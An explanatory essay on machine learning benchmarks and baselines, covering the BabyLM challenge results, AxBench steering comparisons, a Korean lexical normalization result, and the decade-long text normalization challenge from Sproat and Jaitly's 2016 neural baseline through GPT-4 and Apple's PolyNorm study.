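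Freiesleben and Zezulka's paper on the epistemology of benchmarking supports part of the criticism. They describe an "iron rule" in machine learning that researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best existing score. But they also recognize what such contests can achieve. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, whose protein structure models had far outperformed earlier methods in a long-running challenge called CASP.

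They recommend that researchers state what they want to infer from a score, list the assumptions this requires, look for evidence on each, and narrow the claim to what that evidence supports. For the 2016 inflection task, "neural networks are better at inflection" would become "these networks are better in these ten languages with about this much data". For the past tense, the procedure would expose the unsupported assumption that the more accurate program works more like a person.

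Freiesleben and Zezulka's advice can prevent a bad inference from a benchmark, but it can't make up for research that nobody did because no benchmark rewarded it. To encourage that research, organisers have to reward other things. Funders have tried to close Godfrey's gap with tasks that involve unfamiliar subject matter, surprise languages or very little data. The 100-example condition at SIGMORPHON led teams to work on built-in preferences and artificial training data, which had mattered much less with 10,000 examples. BabyLM similarly limits how much text language models can learn from. Teams still compete on scores in these tasks, but they have a reason to work on methods that would lose if data were unlimited.

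## How baselines are chosen and why some are not beaten

A new method can beat a baseline because the method is good or because the baseline is poor. Researchers often spend months adjusting their own system and leave the older one at its default settings, which can make the comparison misleading. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) used a program to search for the best settings for the LSTM, a recurrent network design from 1997. On two standard tests of predicting text, the retuned LSTM did better than newer designs that had seemed to overtake it.

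Suppose an old model scores 85 with default settings and 89 after careful tuning, while a new one scores 88 after the same amount of tuning. A paper that compares the new model with the untuned old one will report a gain of three points, although the old model is one point better when both are tuned. Organisers can prevent this by tuning the baseline as thoroughly as entrants would tune their entries.

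### Kinds of baseline

| Baseline | Example | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial rule | Replace each word with its most frequent correction in the training data | The system has learned more than the commonest answers |
| Partial-input model | Answer questions about a picture without seeing it | The system probably uses the missing part of the input |
| System in use | Ask a language model, in plain words, to mention a topic | Users might gain by switching |
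| Tuned strong model | Last year's winner, retrained under this year's rules | The method improves on the best one known |
| Organisers' own method | The two networks in the 2016 text normalization challenge | Somebody can do better than the organisers did |

A partial-input model tests the data as much as the entrants. Suppose a network given only the token to be read, such as "123", reads 97% of tokens correctly, and a network given the whole sentence does no better. The test then hardly requires context, and no score on it can show that a system uses context well. The two networks should be identical apart from the input, because a difference in design could also affect their scores.

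The organisers' own baseline is the hardest to interpret, because its strength depends on how much they wanted it to succeed. Sproat and Jaitly's baseline, for example, came from an approach they doubted would work. A half-hearted attempt would have supported their view but also made their challenge easier to win.

### Why a baseline may go unbeaten

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The baseline uses a strong method | Have outsiders retrain it with their own code and see whether it still wins |
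| The score is near its ceiling | Compare it with human scores, and count how many of the remaining errors come from faulty reference answers |
| The organisers had more computing or saw the tests earlier | Retrain the baseline on an entrant's budget, and score both on tasks that neither side has seen |
| Test items leaked into the baseline's training data | Search the data for them, and score the baseline on new items |
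| The test is too small to show gains | Calculate the smallest gain it could reliably detect |
| Few people made a serious attempt | Count the teams, find out what they were aiming for, and look for better results published elsewhere |

The number of teams affects how likely a baseline is to go unbeaten. If each team had a one in five chance of beating it, three teams would all fail about half the time, but eleven teams would all fail less than one time in ten.

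### BabyLM's rules

BabyLM is a yearly challenge that limits how much text a language model may learn from. Hu, Mueller and colleagues estimate in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) that children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, whereas developers train current models on trillions. The organisers want models that help scientists study how people learn language, and they want research to be affordable for groups outside large companies.

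*Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) announced three tracks for the first round. Two of them, Strict-Small and Strict, came with fixed datasets of 10 million and 100 million words, and the third limited only the amount of text. Strict-Small and Strict still exist, but since 2024 entrants have been able to use their own text within the word limit. The challenge also added a Multimodal track in 2024, for models that learn from text and pictures.

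BLiMP, one of the main tests, measures whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair a higher probability. The (Super)GLUE tasks test understanding after some further training, and EWoK tests everyday knowledge. The organisers keep some tasks hidden until two weeks before the deadline, so entrants have little time to tune their systems to them.

### Child-like training orders

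Many entrants have tried curriculum learning, which means training a model on simple text before difficult text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the organisers' account of the 2023 round, describes these attempts as largely unsuccessful, although a few brought modest gains. The winning entries used LTG-BERT, a network designed for small amounts of data.

Curriculum learning was the most popular approach again in 2024. Hu and colleagues estimated that it lowered the average score on text tasks by 3.6 points after adjusting for the other approaches each team used (*p* = 0.055). The teams chose their own methods, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. Still, many teams had now failed with curriculum learning under the same limits on text, so one poor implementation is unlikely to explain the failures.

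The evidence is mainly against training orders that people design. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which the model's own behaviour determined which text it was trained on next. Some chose the text that most affected the model's predictions, and others chose the text for which its predictions were most uncertain. Both methods worked better than orders based on human ideas of what is easy.

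### The 2024 round

Hu and colleagues admit that the 2023 baselines were "selected and trained relatively naively". For 2024 the organisers used designs from the previous year's best entries, but entrants still beat these baselines easily on text. GPT-BERT, which won both text tracks, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden within a sentence. In the Strict track it averaged 75.7 on the text tasks, compared with 64.8 for the best baseline.

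The round drew 31 papers and 64 models, but only eight of the models, from three teams, were in the Multimodal track. None beat the baselines, and the organisers didn't name a winner. The best entry came closer than this suggests:

| Vision task | Best entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| VQA (questions about pictures) | 51.9 | 52.3 |
| Winoground (matching descriptions to pictures) | 57.8 | 51.6 |
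| DevBench (hidden task) | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| Average | 52.6 | 54.5 |

The entry would have led by almost three points on the two public tasks alone. It lost on the hidden one, and also on text, by 61.3 to 65.2. It may have lost on the hidden task because its makers had tuned it too closely to the public ones. But the organisers knew about DevBench before the entrants did, which could also have helped the baseline. Testing both systems on a task new to everyone would help distinguish these explanations.

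Scores also rose with the amount of computation used in training. Hu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and found that each step up a logarithmic scale of training computation was associated with 2.7 more points (*p* < 0.01). Some teams trained their models on the same text dozens of times, and one successful entry made 72 passes over its data. Teams with more computing may also have had more experience, so the estimate probably reflects both.

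### The 2025 limit and its results

In response, the organisers limited the number of words a model could read in training, counting repeats, to 100 million in Strict-Small and a billion in the other tracks. For most entrants this meant ten passes through the training data. A larger model still does more computing for each word, although Charpentier and colleagues call the rule a limit on computing. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for the following round, explains that the organisers chose not to restrict computing itself, partly because measuring it is harder than counting words and might put people off entering.

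The 2025 round also added an Interaction track, in which a larger teacher model could correct or grade a model's writing. A new human-likeness score measured, among other things, whether words to which a model gave a low probability also slowed human readers. The table shows the best entry and the best baseline in each track. The 2024 figures average scores on text tasks, or on vision tasks for the Multimodal track. The 2025 figures average the language and human-likeness scores, so they aren't comparable with the 2024 figures.

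| Year and track | Teams | Best entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Strict | 11 | 75.7 | 64.8 |
| 2024 Strict-Small | 18 | 70.4 | 61.6 |
| 2024 Multimodal | 3 | 52.6 | 54.5 |
| 2025 Strict | 4 | 39.0 | 43.5 |
| 2025 Strict-Small | 9 | 42.3 | 37.4 |
| 2025 Multimodal | 1 | 19.9 | 31.1 |
| 2025 Interaction | 4 | 37.6 | 37.3 |

Two versions of the 2025 abstract differ on which tracks had entries that beat the best earlier methods. The version in the catalogue entry for Charpentier and colleagues lists Strict and Interaction. The version in the final paper lists Strict-Small and Interaction, and the paper's results support this.

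Most of the almost five-point lead in Strict-Small came from human-likeness, an unstable measure, so the win is less solid than the lead suggests. One GPT-BERT baseline scored 9.5 or 18.9 on human-likeness, depending on which of two methods the organisers used to get predictions from the same network. Two versions of one entry scored 58.0 and 58.3 on the language tasks but 26.7 and 8.4 on human-likeness. On the language tasks alone, the best entry beat the best baseline by only one point. The lead in Interaction was 0.3 points, which could easily be luck.

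The amount of computing used to train a model mattered less in 2025. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computing and scores in the Strict or Strict-Small tracks, and a positive one only in the Interaction track. The limit on words may have weakened the relationship, though the round also had only half as many models as the year before.

### Which causes fit BabyLM

No entry in Strict beat the GPT-BERT baseline, which was the 2024 winner retrained under the new limit. Because of that limit, extra passes over the data cannot explain its lead. The most likely cause is a strong method, since GPT-BERT had also beaten the 2024 baselines by about ten points. Entrants did better against the weaker GPT-2 baseline, an older design that the organisers trained without special adjustments. The winner of the human-likeness award averaged 36.6, which narrowly beat GPT-2's 36.2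 but was well below GPT-BERT's 43.5.

The organisers may have had an advantage in skill. Lucas Charpentier, one of GPT-BERT's two designers, had become an organiser by 2025 and helped train the baselines. The organisers also reported six scores for GPT-BERT in each text track, from three versions scored in two ways, and chance tends to inflate the best of six scores a little. But on the language tasks the gap in the Strict track was 4.6 points, and five of the six scores were higher than any entry's. An outside team could check how much skill mattered by training GPT-BERT from the published description.

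The number of teams in the Strict track fell from eleven to four as the baseline got stronger, so a lack of entrants probably also helps explain why the baseline wasn't beaten. A ceiling on scores is an unlikely explanation, because although the best Strict model of 2024 came within 2.5 points of people on BLiMP, models remained well below them on (Super)GLUE. Leakage from the official training text wouldn't specifically favour the baseline, because entrants could use the same text.

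In the Multimodal track, the lack of entrants is a much better explanation for why the baseline went unbeaten in the competition. The only model in 2025 came from a workshop paper that aimed to make networks small enough for portable devices, rather than to get the highest score. The track's design may also have held people back. Another workshop paper, by Ganescu and colleagues, pointed out that the picture data came in a processed form that could limit what a model learned. Charpentier and colleagues report that Ganescu's group still outperformed the baselines with models built outside the competition.

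For 2026 the organisers merged the Multimodal and Interaction tracks into the text tracks. Choshen and colleagues attribute the change to too few submissions and weak results. Entrants can still use pictures or a teacher model, but their models now compete directly with those that learn from text alone.

### The 2026 leaderboard

The 2026 round has a new Multilingual track, in which entrants decide how to divide 100 million words between English, Dutch and Chinese. In Strict-Small, the GPT-2 baseline scored 37.38 overall, and many entries have beaten it. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an entry that scored 37.91 and ranked only 60th of 127. According to the paper, its comparison with GPT-2 isn't controlled, because the entries used larger networks and a different training algorithm.

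A July copy of the leaderboard in *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) lists the stronger GPT-BERT baseline far lower, at 28.46. This score is misleading because three of the baseline's nine task results are missing, and its average for language tasks equals the one obtained by counting them as zero. If it had matched GPT-2 on those three tasks, its overall score would have been about 40.2. An entry at 38 therefore beats the official GPT-2 baseline but would probably lose to GPT-BERT with complete results.

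By 8 September 2026, the leader was a model with a score of 42.25, built by Qiushi Engine, an autonomous research system developed by Yang, Zhu and colleagues. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists 41.80 as the best score from anyone else. At least ten entries scored above 40.2, so they would probably have beaten the stronger baseline as well.

The order at the top is less certain. One of the nine tasks, GlobalPIQA, asks about everyday physical actions. It has 103 questions with four options and 100 with two, and the two groups count equally, so guessing scores 37.5% on average. GPT-2, the baseline, scored 35.09%, so an entrant could expect to beat it on this task by guessing. The ten models that Yang and colleagues compare scored between 36.08% and 40.68%. The standard error for guessing is about 3.3 points, so none of them did clearly better than chance.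 Luck on GlobalPIQA alone can move an overall score by about 0.4 points, nearly as much as Qiushi Engine's lead over its closest rival.

### Korean spelling in MultiLexNorm++

A very simple baseline can also go unbeaten. Lexical normalization replaces informal spellings in social media posts with standard ones, which is a different task from working out how to say "6ft". *MultiLexNorm++* (Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added five Asian languages to an existing benchmark for lexical normalization. Its simplest baseline replaces each word with its most frequent correction in the training data. This baseline came first in only one of 17 language settings, Korean, where it beat four large language models and ÚFAL, the previous best system.

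Buaphet and colleagues report an accuracy on Korean of 92.5% for the baseline and about 78% for the language models, but the 78% is probably a mistake. They also report how many errors each system removes compared with a program that leaves every word unchanged. For Korean, these figures imply an accuracy of about 91% for the language models and 92% for the program that changes nothing. The same calculation gives the published accuracies for Thai and Japanese, so the mistake seems to be in the Korean figures.

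The baseline still did best, but by a small number of words. The published percentages fit a Korean test with 126 words that needed correcting:

| System | Right corrections | Wrong changes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent correction | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| ÚFAL | 22 | 25 | −3 |

The language models had an average net loss of between 9 and 19 words. They were part of a larger system in which one program flagged suspicious words, a lookup table corrected the familiar ones, and the language model handled the rest. They therefore had help from a table much like the baseline, but they still lost to the baseline because they made too many bad changes of their own, while it changed only 14 words.

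ÚFAL did better when Buaphet and colleagues broke the Korean letters into parts and mapped them to the Latin alphabet. Its net gain rose to 6 words, only two fewer than the baseline's. A test this small can't show which is better. The language models also had a disadvantage, since each was given only eight examples of the task while ÚFAL was trained on it. All four date from 2024 or early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about newer models. A better test would need several times as much Korean text and a recent model trained for the task.

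### Prompting in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of steering a language model, which means getting it to work a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. Its baseline is the usual method, asking for the concept in the prompt. Some researchers hoped to get better control by changing the model's internal activity instead, and *AxBench* tests several methods that do this.

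One method, difference-in-means, subtracts the model's average internal activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts that contain it, then adds the difference to the model's activity as the model writes. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the activity into thousands of features. Researchers look for a feature that responds to the concept and amplify it.

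A language model judges each answer on whether it includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The final score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

Here *c*, *i* and *f* are the points for concept, instruction and fluency. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but one with 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. This penalizes a common fault of steering, where the model mentions the bridge constantly but stops making sense. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the steering strength and another five to score it.

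Wu and colleagues tested two sizes of Gemma 2, a model from Google. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than difference-in-means. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues had invented, was the only method working on the model's internal activity that was competitive with prompting and fine-tuning.

Prompting had a large advantage because Google had already trained these models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suggest in *Steering LLMs?* that this can make the baseline seem unfair. The baseline is a fair guide to practice, since anyone who can steer a model this way can usually prompt it too, but it is a poor test of whether internal methods work at all. Researchers could measure the advantage by repeating the comparison on a version of the model without instruction training. They could also change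 the judge, because one OpenAI model writes the prompts and another scores the answers, and the two may share biases.

Jørgensen and Hansen tried to improve the results for sparse autoencoders. They suspected that the features' labels, which language models had written, were poor. To find features that matched a topic, they used posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag posts by topic. A feature matched baseball, for example, if it was active on posts about baseball and rarely on others. After discarding features with little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches and set the steering strength separately for each one.

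With these changes, sparse autoencoders came close to the published score for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA favours sparse autoencoders, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a good feature, whereas the LoRA score came from AxBench's own list of concepts. Their result suggests that bad labels caused part of the original failure, but it doesn't show how large a part. To find out, researchers would have to set the list of concepts before looking for features and count every concept without a good feature as a failure.

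## What an unbeaten baseline shows: text normalization from 2017 to 2026

When nobody beats a baseline, it is tempting to conclude that nobody can. The strength of that conclusion depends on how many teams tried and how likely each was to succeed. Suppose a method can do a task, and each serious attempt has an independent probability *q* of showing it. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If the method can't do the task, every attempt fails. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the method can do the task after *n* failures:

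*P* = (1 − *q*)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

| Failed attempts | If *q* is 0.05 | If *q* is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 26% |
| 10 | 37% | 3% |
| 50 | 7% | almost 0% |

Ten failures nearly refute the claim if the teams were capable, but barely change its probability if each attempt was unlikely to succeed anyway. The probability falls below 5% after nine failures if *q* is 0.3, and after 58 if *q* is 0.05.

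In practice nobody knows *q*, which weakens the inference. If *q* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3, the claim still has a 24% probability after ten failures. Using the average value of *q* would give 13%, which is too low because a run of failures is also evidence that the attempts were weak. Attempts are also rarely independent. Ten teams that train similar networks on the same files provide little more evidence than one. A failure counts only if somebody checked whether the attempt met the condition, and it is weak evidence about methods that nobody had invented yet.

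### The Kaggle contests

Google ran two text normalization contests on Kaggle in late 2017. According to the University of Stuttgart, 260 teams entered the English contest and 162 the Russian one. *MLE-Dojo* (2025), a collection of Kaggle tasks for testing AI models, lists plain accuracy as the measure for both, so reading pounds as euros was penalized no more than a wrong grammatical ending. The contests therefore didn't test the same thing as the 2016 challenge, and their entries don't count as attempts at it.

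A team led by Aleksei Mokeev won the Russian contest with techniques from neural machine translation and came seventh in English. So a neural system could be the most accurate of many entries, but the ranking doesn't measure how often it made unrecoverable errors, which leave a listener with the wrong meaning.

In Russian, the ranking may have penalised correct readings. Wizwand's *Text Normalization on Russ. Text Norm*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists medal cut-offs of 99% for gold, 98.2% for silver and 97.5% for bronze. Kestrel, Google's largely hand-built system, had again supplied the reference answers. If those answers were wrong as often as in the original Russian test, a system that read everything correctly would have scored about 97.9% and won only bronze, behind entries that reproduced some of Kestrel's mistakes.

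The organisers made new test sets of 70,000 Wikipedia sentences per language for the contests. By then Kestrel divided some text differently, treating "5 kilograms" as one token instead of two as in the original data. Zhang and colleagues tested a network trained on the original data, and its accuracy on English measures fell from 97.2% on the old test to 73.3% on the new one. They conceded that the new test might seem unfair, but pointed out that new data often differ in such ways.

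The network's overall English accuracy on the contest data was 99.2%, well below the gold cut-off of 99.7% given in Wizwand's *text normalization*. A few rules for the new tokens could have closed much of the gap, so the best entrants didn't necessarily have better networks.

### Networks that beat the 2016 scores

Zhang and colleagues, including Sproat, made the most thorough attempt on the original test. Their model uses separate networks to summarise the whole sentence, and another network to combine that summary with the characters of the token to be read. The 2016 attention-based network took in only three words on either side of the token. They trained the new model on about 10 million English tokens and 11 million Russian ones, a small part of the released data.

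The table compares it with the 2016 network. Neither used a finite-state filter.

| Class | English, 2016 | English, 2019 | Russian, 2016 | Russian, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 99.7% | 99.84% | 99.3% | 99.65% |
| Dates | 99.9% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| Cardinal numbers | 98.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 97.2% |
| Measures | 98.6% | 97.2% | 88.3% | 92.2% |
| Money | 97.2% | 97.3% | 84.2% | 89.5% |
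| Times | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

In Russian the new network equalled or beat the old one in every class shown. In English it did worse on dates and misread two more of the 142 measures. Within three years, a purely neural system had beaten the baseline's overall accuracy in both languages. But it still made silly errors, and avoiding those mattered more to Sproat and Jaitly than overall accuracy. On the contest data it read "45 minutes" as "forty five millimeters" and 60 billion Pakistani rupees as "six hundred billion euros".

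Zhang and colleagues also trained a Transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, to translate whole written sentences into spoken ones. It turned "they've been outside" into "they avenue been outside" and "Yahoo!" into "o m l". In another experiment, they trained a network to reconstruct the written token from its internal state, which should have discouraged it from ignoring the input. This made no significant difference on the contest data, with about a million tokens in each language.

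Their most informative test used Kestrel's English output after people had corrected it. Three annotators checked each file, and trained linguists settled the cases where all three disagreed. On 540,000 test tokens, the network with a finite-state filter differed from the corrected answers 4,330 times. The researchers reviewed these differences and found that 2,794 were not errors, which left 1,536 errors, or 0.28% of tokens. From a sample of the annotators' corrections, they estimated that Kestrel had made about 3,600 errors, or 0.67%.

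The filter contributed little to this lead, since it changed only 80 readings. Without it, the network would have made about 1,616 errors, fewer than half as many as Kestrel. Kestrel's error count is probably too low, because the annotators left some of its mistakes uncorrected, including 97 readings that spelled out a word such as "UNESCO" letter by letter.

But all 80 readings that the filter corrected were unrecoverable errors, such as 90 million euros read as dollars. The network alone therefore made at least one unrecoverable error per 6,750 tokens. Other such errors got past the filter, including the Roman numeral II read as "the third". The network was more accurate than Kestrel overall, but it made mistakes that Kestrel would never make.

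Zhang and colleagues conjectured that a different architecture alone would not eliminate these errors. Their evidence supports this for the networks of the time, which were trained on a few million aligned tokens, but supports it much more weakly for models pretrained on other text.

### How many attempts there were

In 2022 Sproat listed six publications from other groups that the released data had helped inspire. He judged that newer models were better but still made unrecoverable errors. The same was true when researchers replaced the 2019 network with BERT, a language model Google had trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

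Few of these attempts provide direct evidence of failure. In *Text normalization using memory augmented neural networks*, Pramanik and Hussain (2018) used a network with a separate memory that it learns to read and write. They trained it on the first two English files and the first four Russian ones, then tested it on the same lines as the 2016 baseline. They reported that it avoided unrecoverable errors in dates such as "11/10/2008", but it still made such errors elsewhere. Yolchuyeva, Németh and Gyires-Tóth tried convolutional networks, which look for patterns in short stretches of input. They didn't report whether their system made unrecoverable errors. Zhang and colleagues assumed that it did, because its accuracy on each class was no better than their own.

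A generous count gives three documented failures: the 2019 networks, the BERT experiments and the memory network. If the prior probability of the claim is 50%, these failures reduce it to between 26% and 46% for the values of *q* in the table. If the prior is 90% and *q* is 0.3, they reduce it only to 76%. Sproat was similarly optimistic and expected neural methods to succeed eventually.

Sproat feared instead that too few people would try, because text normalization "does not seem exciting enough to enough people". He also suggested why the attempts so far might have had little chance of success. People are taught to read numbers rather than learning from millions of aligned examples, and even so, 69% of French sixth-graders in one study could not write a long number name in digits. Nor does anyone learn that "ha" means "hectare" by seeing the two side by side many times. He thought a system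 would need similar knowledge from outside the aligned data, such as an encyclopedia or a dictionary might supply, and large language models do learn from that kind of text.

### GPT-4 against Kestrel

Researchers at Nvidia answered Sproat in *A Chat About Boring Problems* with an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4. They chose 28 sentences that covered each class of expression at least twice and put them in the prompt with Kestrel's readings, without training the model for the task. They collected 20 outputs for each new sentence and kept the most common one.

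The test had 7,551 English sentences from the 2016 data. The researchers first removed differences that didn't matter, such as "August fourth" for "fourth of August", along with remarks that the model had added. GPT-4 still differed from Kestrel's answers on 540 sentences. They then examined these by hand and classified the errors of both systems:

| Type of error | GPT-4 | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
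| Unsuitable format, such as a birth date read digit by digit | 64 | 143 |
| Mishandled foreign text | 12 | 26 |
| Paraphrase | 12 | 1 |
| Added words | 10 | 3 |
| "Corrected" spelling or grammar | 6 | 0 |
| Other | 4 | 0 |
| Total reported | 108 | 174 |

(Kestrel's errors add up to 173, one fewer than the reported total.)

GPT-4 made 38% fewer errors than Kestrel. Its whole advantage came from format and foreign-text errors, of which it made 76 to Kestrel's 169. It made more errors of other types, 32 to Kestrel's 4, and these types mostly involve changing what the text says. For example, GPT-4 read "it was originally mooted" as "it was originally suggested".

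GPT-4 also made nine unrecoverable errors, while Kestrel made one. GPT-4 turned the code "004913" into "four zero four nine one three", and Kestrel read "9/11" as "nine elevenths". If the ten errors fell on different sentences, two equally reliable systems would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. The researchers considered most of GPT-4's errors mild and called only about three egregious. "Eighteen ninety three ninety fourths" for "1893 - 94", for instance, keeps the digits. Three errors against one could easily be chance, so the comparison depends on how strictly one defines an unrecoverable error.

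The researchers also looked for Kestrel's errors only where its answer differed from GPT-4's, so a mistake that both systems made counted as correct for both. This doesn't affect the gap of 66 errors, but it makes GPT-4's relative advantage look larger. If the systems shared 50 errors, GPT-4's total would be 158 and Kestrel's 224, so GPT-4 would have made 29% fewer errors instead of 38%. GPT-4 may also have made more than the nine unrecoverable errors that were found.

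GPT-4 could plausibly share Kestrel's errors, because the examples in its prompt came from Kestrel and it might have been trained on the test answers, which had been public for years. But it didn't simply reproduce those answers, since its output differed from Kestrel's on hundreds of sentences and was usually right or at least acceptable in those cases.

The experiment was also narrower than the challenge. The Nvidia researchers left out Russian and filtered out foreign text where they could. GPT-4 also hadn't learned the task from the challenge data alone. The researchers expected a network built specifically for text normalization to do even better than a general model, but they didn't test such a network.

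It isn't even clear that GPT-4 made unrecoverable errors less often than the 2016 baseline. The 7,551 sentences appear to be nearly all of the standard English test, which would put GPT-4's rate at roughly one such error per 10,000 tokens. Sproat and Jaitly gave examples of such errors by their own networks but no total, so GPT-4's rate can't be compared with theirs.

The researchers suggested that adding a few explicit constraints to the model's output could make unrecoverable errors "non-existent". They may well be right, but a model with those constraints would be the kind of hybrid Sproat had been recommending.

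### Apple's comparison in eight languages

*PolyNorm* (Wong, Alshehri and colleagues, 2025) compared two OpenAI models with the rule-based system behind Apple's Siri. Its benchmark has 540 items per language, 20 for each of 27 kinds of expression. These include dates, money, sports scores, chemical formulas and stock tickers. The language model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the items, and language experts edited and verified them.

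In English, GPT-4o had a word error rate of 4.28%, compared with 9.84% for the rule-based system. It did better than the rules in all eight languages. The benchmark leaves out Russian but includes Lithuanian, which, like Russian, changes the endings of number words. In Lithuanian, GPT-4o's error rate was 6.99%, compared with 10.04% for the rules, a smaller improvement than in English. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse than the rules in Lithuanian, at 10.54%.

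The size of these gains is uncertain because the test favours systems that follow its conventions. For "05/20/2023", it accepts "may twentieth twenty twenty three" but not "the twentieth of may two thousand and twenty three". The OpenAI models were given 80 to 100 worked examples in the preferred style. The Siri system was older than the benchmark, and nobody had adjusted it to match, although Apple's speech system already expected the preferred date format.

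Some differences that counted against the rules may be inaudible. Wong and colleagues list "fünf und vierzig" instead of "fünfundvierzig", German for 45, as one of the Siri system's errors, but they also say that optional spaces in German compounds don't count as errors. If the scoring program did count this one, a correct reading would have added three word errors, one wrong word and two extra words.

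Word error rate also can't measure how many errors were unrecoverable, since a price read in the wrong currency may add only one wrong word. Wong and colleagues provide good evidence that prompting a language model can replace much of the rule writing, but they don't report how many errors were of the kind the 2016 challenge was about.

### Work in 2026

Recent studies have mostly pursued other goals. In *StreamTN*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) wanted a Chinese system fast enough for live conversation. They fine-tuned a small language model on about 96,000 examples to begin its output before the sentence was complete. They scored systems by F1, which here combines the share of output characters that are correct with the share of reference characters reproduced.

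| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, given the whole sentence | 0.964 |
| Fine-tuned model, starting after four input tokens | 0.894 |
| Open-source rule-based toolkit | 0.785 |
| Same language model with prompting only | 0.487 |

The fine-tuned model clearly beat the rules, but the toolkit used its default settings, and its rules may not cover the equations and chemical formulas in the benchmark. The poor result with prompting is specific to a very small model. As in Apple's study, the researchers didn't count unrecoverable errors.

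Others still prefer rules. In *VietNormalizer*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) released a rule-based program for Vietnamese and argued that a native speaker with linguistic training can write such rules in as little as a few days, without labelled data. Sproat had complained in 2022 that nobody had seriously compared the cost of writing a grammar with the cost of labelling data and training a network. The Vietnamese project shows that rules remain attractive where data are scarce, but it doesn't include that comparison.

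The Kaggle contests are now also used to test AI agents that write and improve machine learning programs on their own. In *ScienceFlow* (2026), an agent reached medal standard in both contests, scoring 99.65% in English and 97.91% in Russian, at listed costs of 15 and 32 cents. Another agent, in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), earned bronze in both.

These results show how easy high accuracy has become, but they don't answer Sproat. The agents aim for a medal scored on plain accuracy, so they have no particular reason to avoid unrecoverable errors. The Russian score of 97.91% could come from a nearly perfect system or from one that makes many errors of its own and copies many of Kestrel's.

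### The broad claim and the original challenge

The broad claim is that neural networks can do text normalization without hand-written grammars. This is true in English if it means making fewer total errors than a hand-built system. The 2019 network made fewer errors when scored against human-corrected answers, and GPT-4 made fewer four years later, given only a few examples. Apple's results suggest that the claim also holds in several other languages.

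If the claim means doing the task without unrecoverable errors, nobody appears to have demonstrated it. But the most recent count is for GPT-4 in 2023, and language models have improved so much since then that a current one would very probably make fewer than nine such errors on the same sentences. Someone would have to test this, ideally on new Russian text with answers from Russian speakers. Counting the errors is feasible, since *Thutmose Tagger* (2022) reports how many unrecoverable errors two neural systems made in Russian on the reverse task, turning spoken forms into written ones.

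The original challenge remains partly open. The 2019 network beat the published overall accuracy in both languages, but no purely neural system trained on the released data appears to have met the challenge's other condition, avoiding silly errors. A large language model can't settle the matter under the 2016 terms, because it was trained on a great deal of other text that may include the test answers.

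Sproat's 2022 version is more permissive. It allows only neural methods but doesn't restrict the training data, so a language model could qualify. GPT-4 fell short because it made unrecoverable errors even in English. Wong and colleagues didn't test Russian or count such errors. This version is therefore also open, though a current model has a much better chance of meeting it than anything available when Sproat wrote.

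### Misreading the result

Li and colleagues write in 2026 that purely neural approaches "may produce rare but severe unrecoverable errors", much as Zhang and colleagues had found seven years earlier. Li and colleagues could have used their own system to check whether this was still true, but they reported only character-level scores. If each new paper repeats the warning without counting these errors again, readers may think it is well established when it rests on a few experiments with older networks.

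Ten years without a winner can mislead in the same way, because the formula depends on the number of attempts, not years. If capable researchers leave a problem because they find it dull or think it hopeless, *n* stops growing and the claim should get no stronger. The baseline's reputation may still grow and discourage the next team. Researchers can also leave the problem without noticing, by working on the same data for a different score, as the agents on Kaggle do.

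The opposite mistake is to treat a success under changed rules as meeting the original challenge. The Nvidia researchers presented their result as a response to Sproat, although they had changed the training data, dropped Russian and replaced "eliminated" with "near non-existent". Wong and colleagues then cited the study for its roughly 40% reduction in errors without mentioning that GPT-4 had made more unrecoverable errors than Kestrel. Someone who read only the later paper could reasonably think that the original challenge had been met.

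Sproat pointed out a similar case in mathematics. In 2020 Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained a network to solve integrals and differential equations, and others cited the work as a neural success on a classic symbolic problem. The network could propose up to 50 answers to each problem, and it got credit if a conventional algebra program found a correct one among them. On some kinds of problem, the result depended heavily on allowing many proposals. The algebra program did much the same job as the finite-state filter in text normalization.
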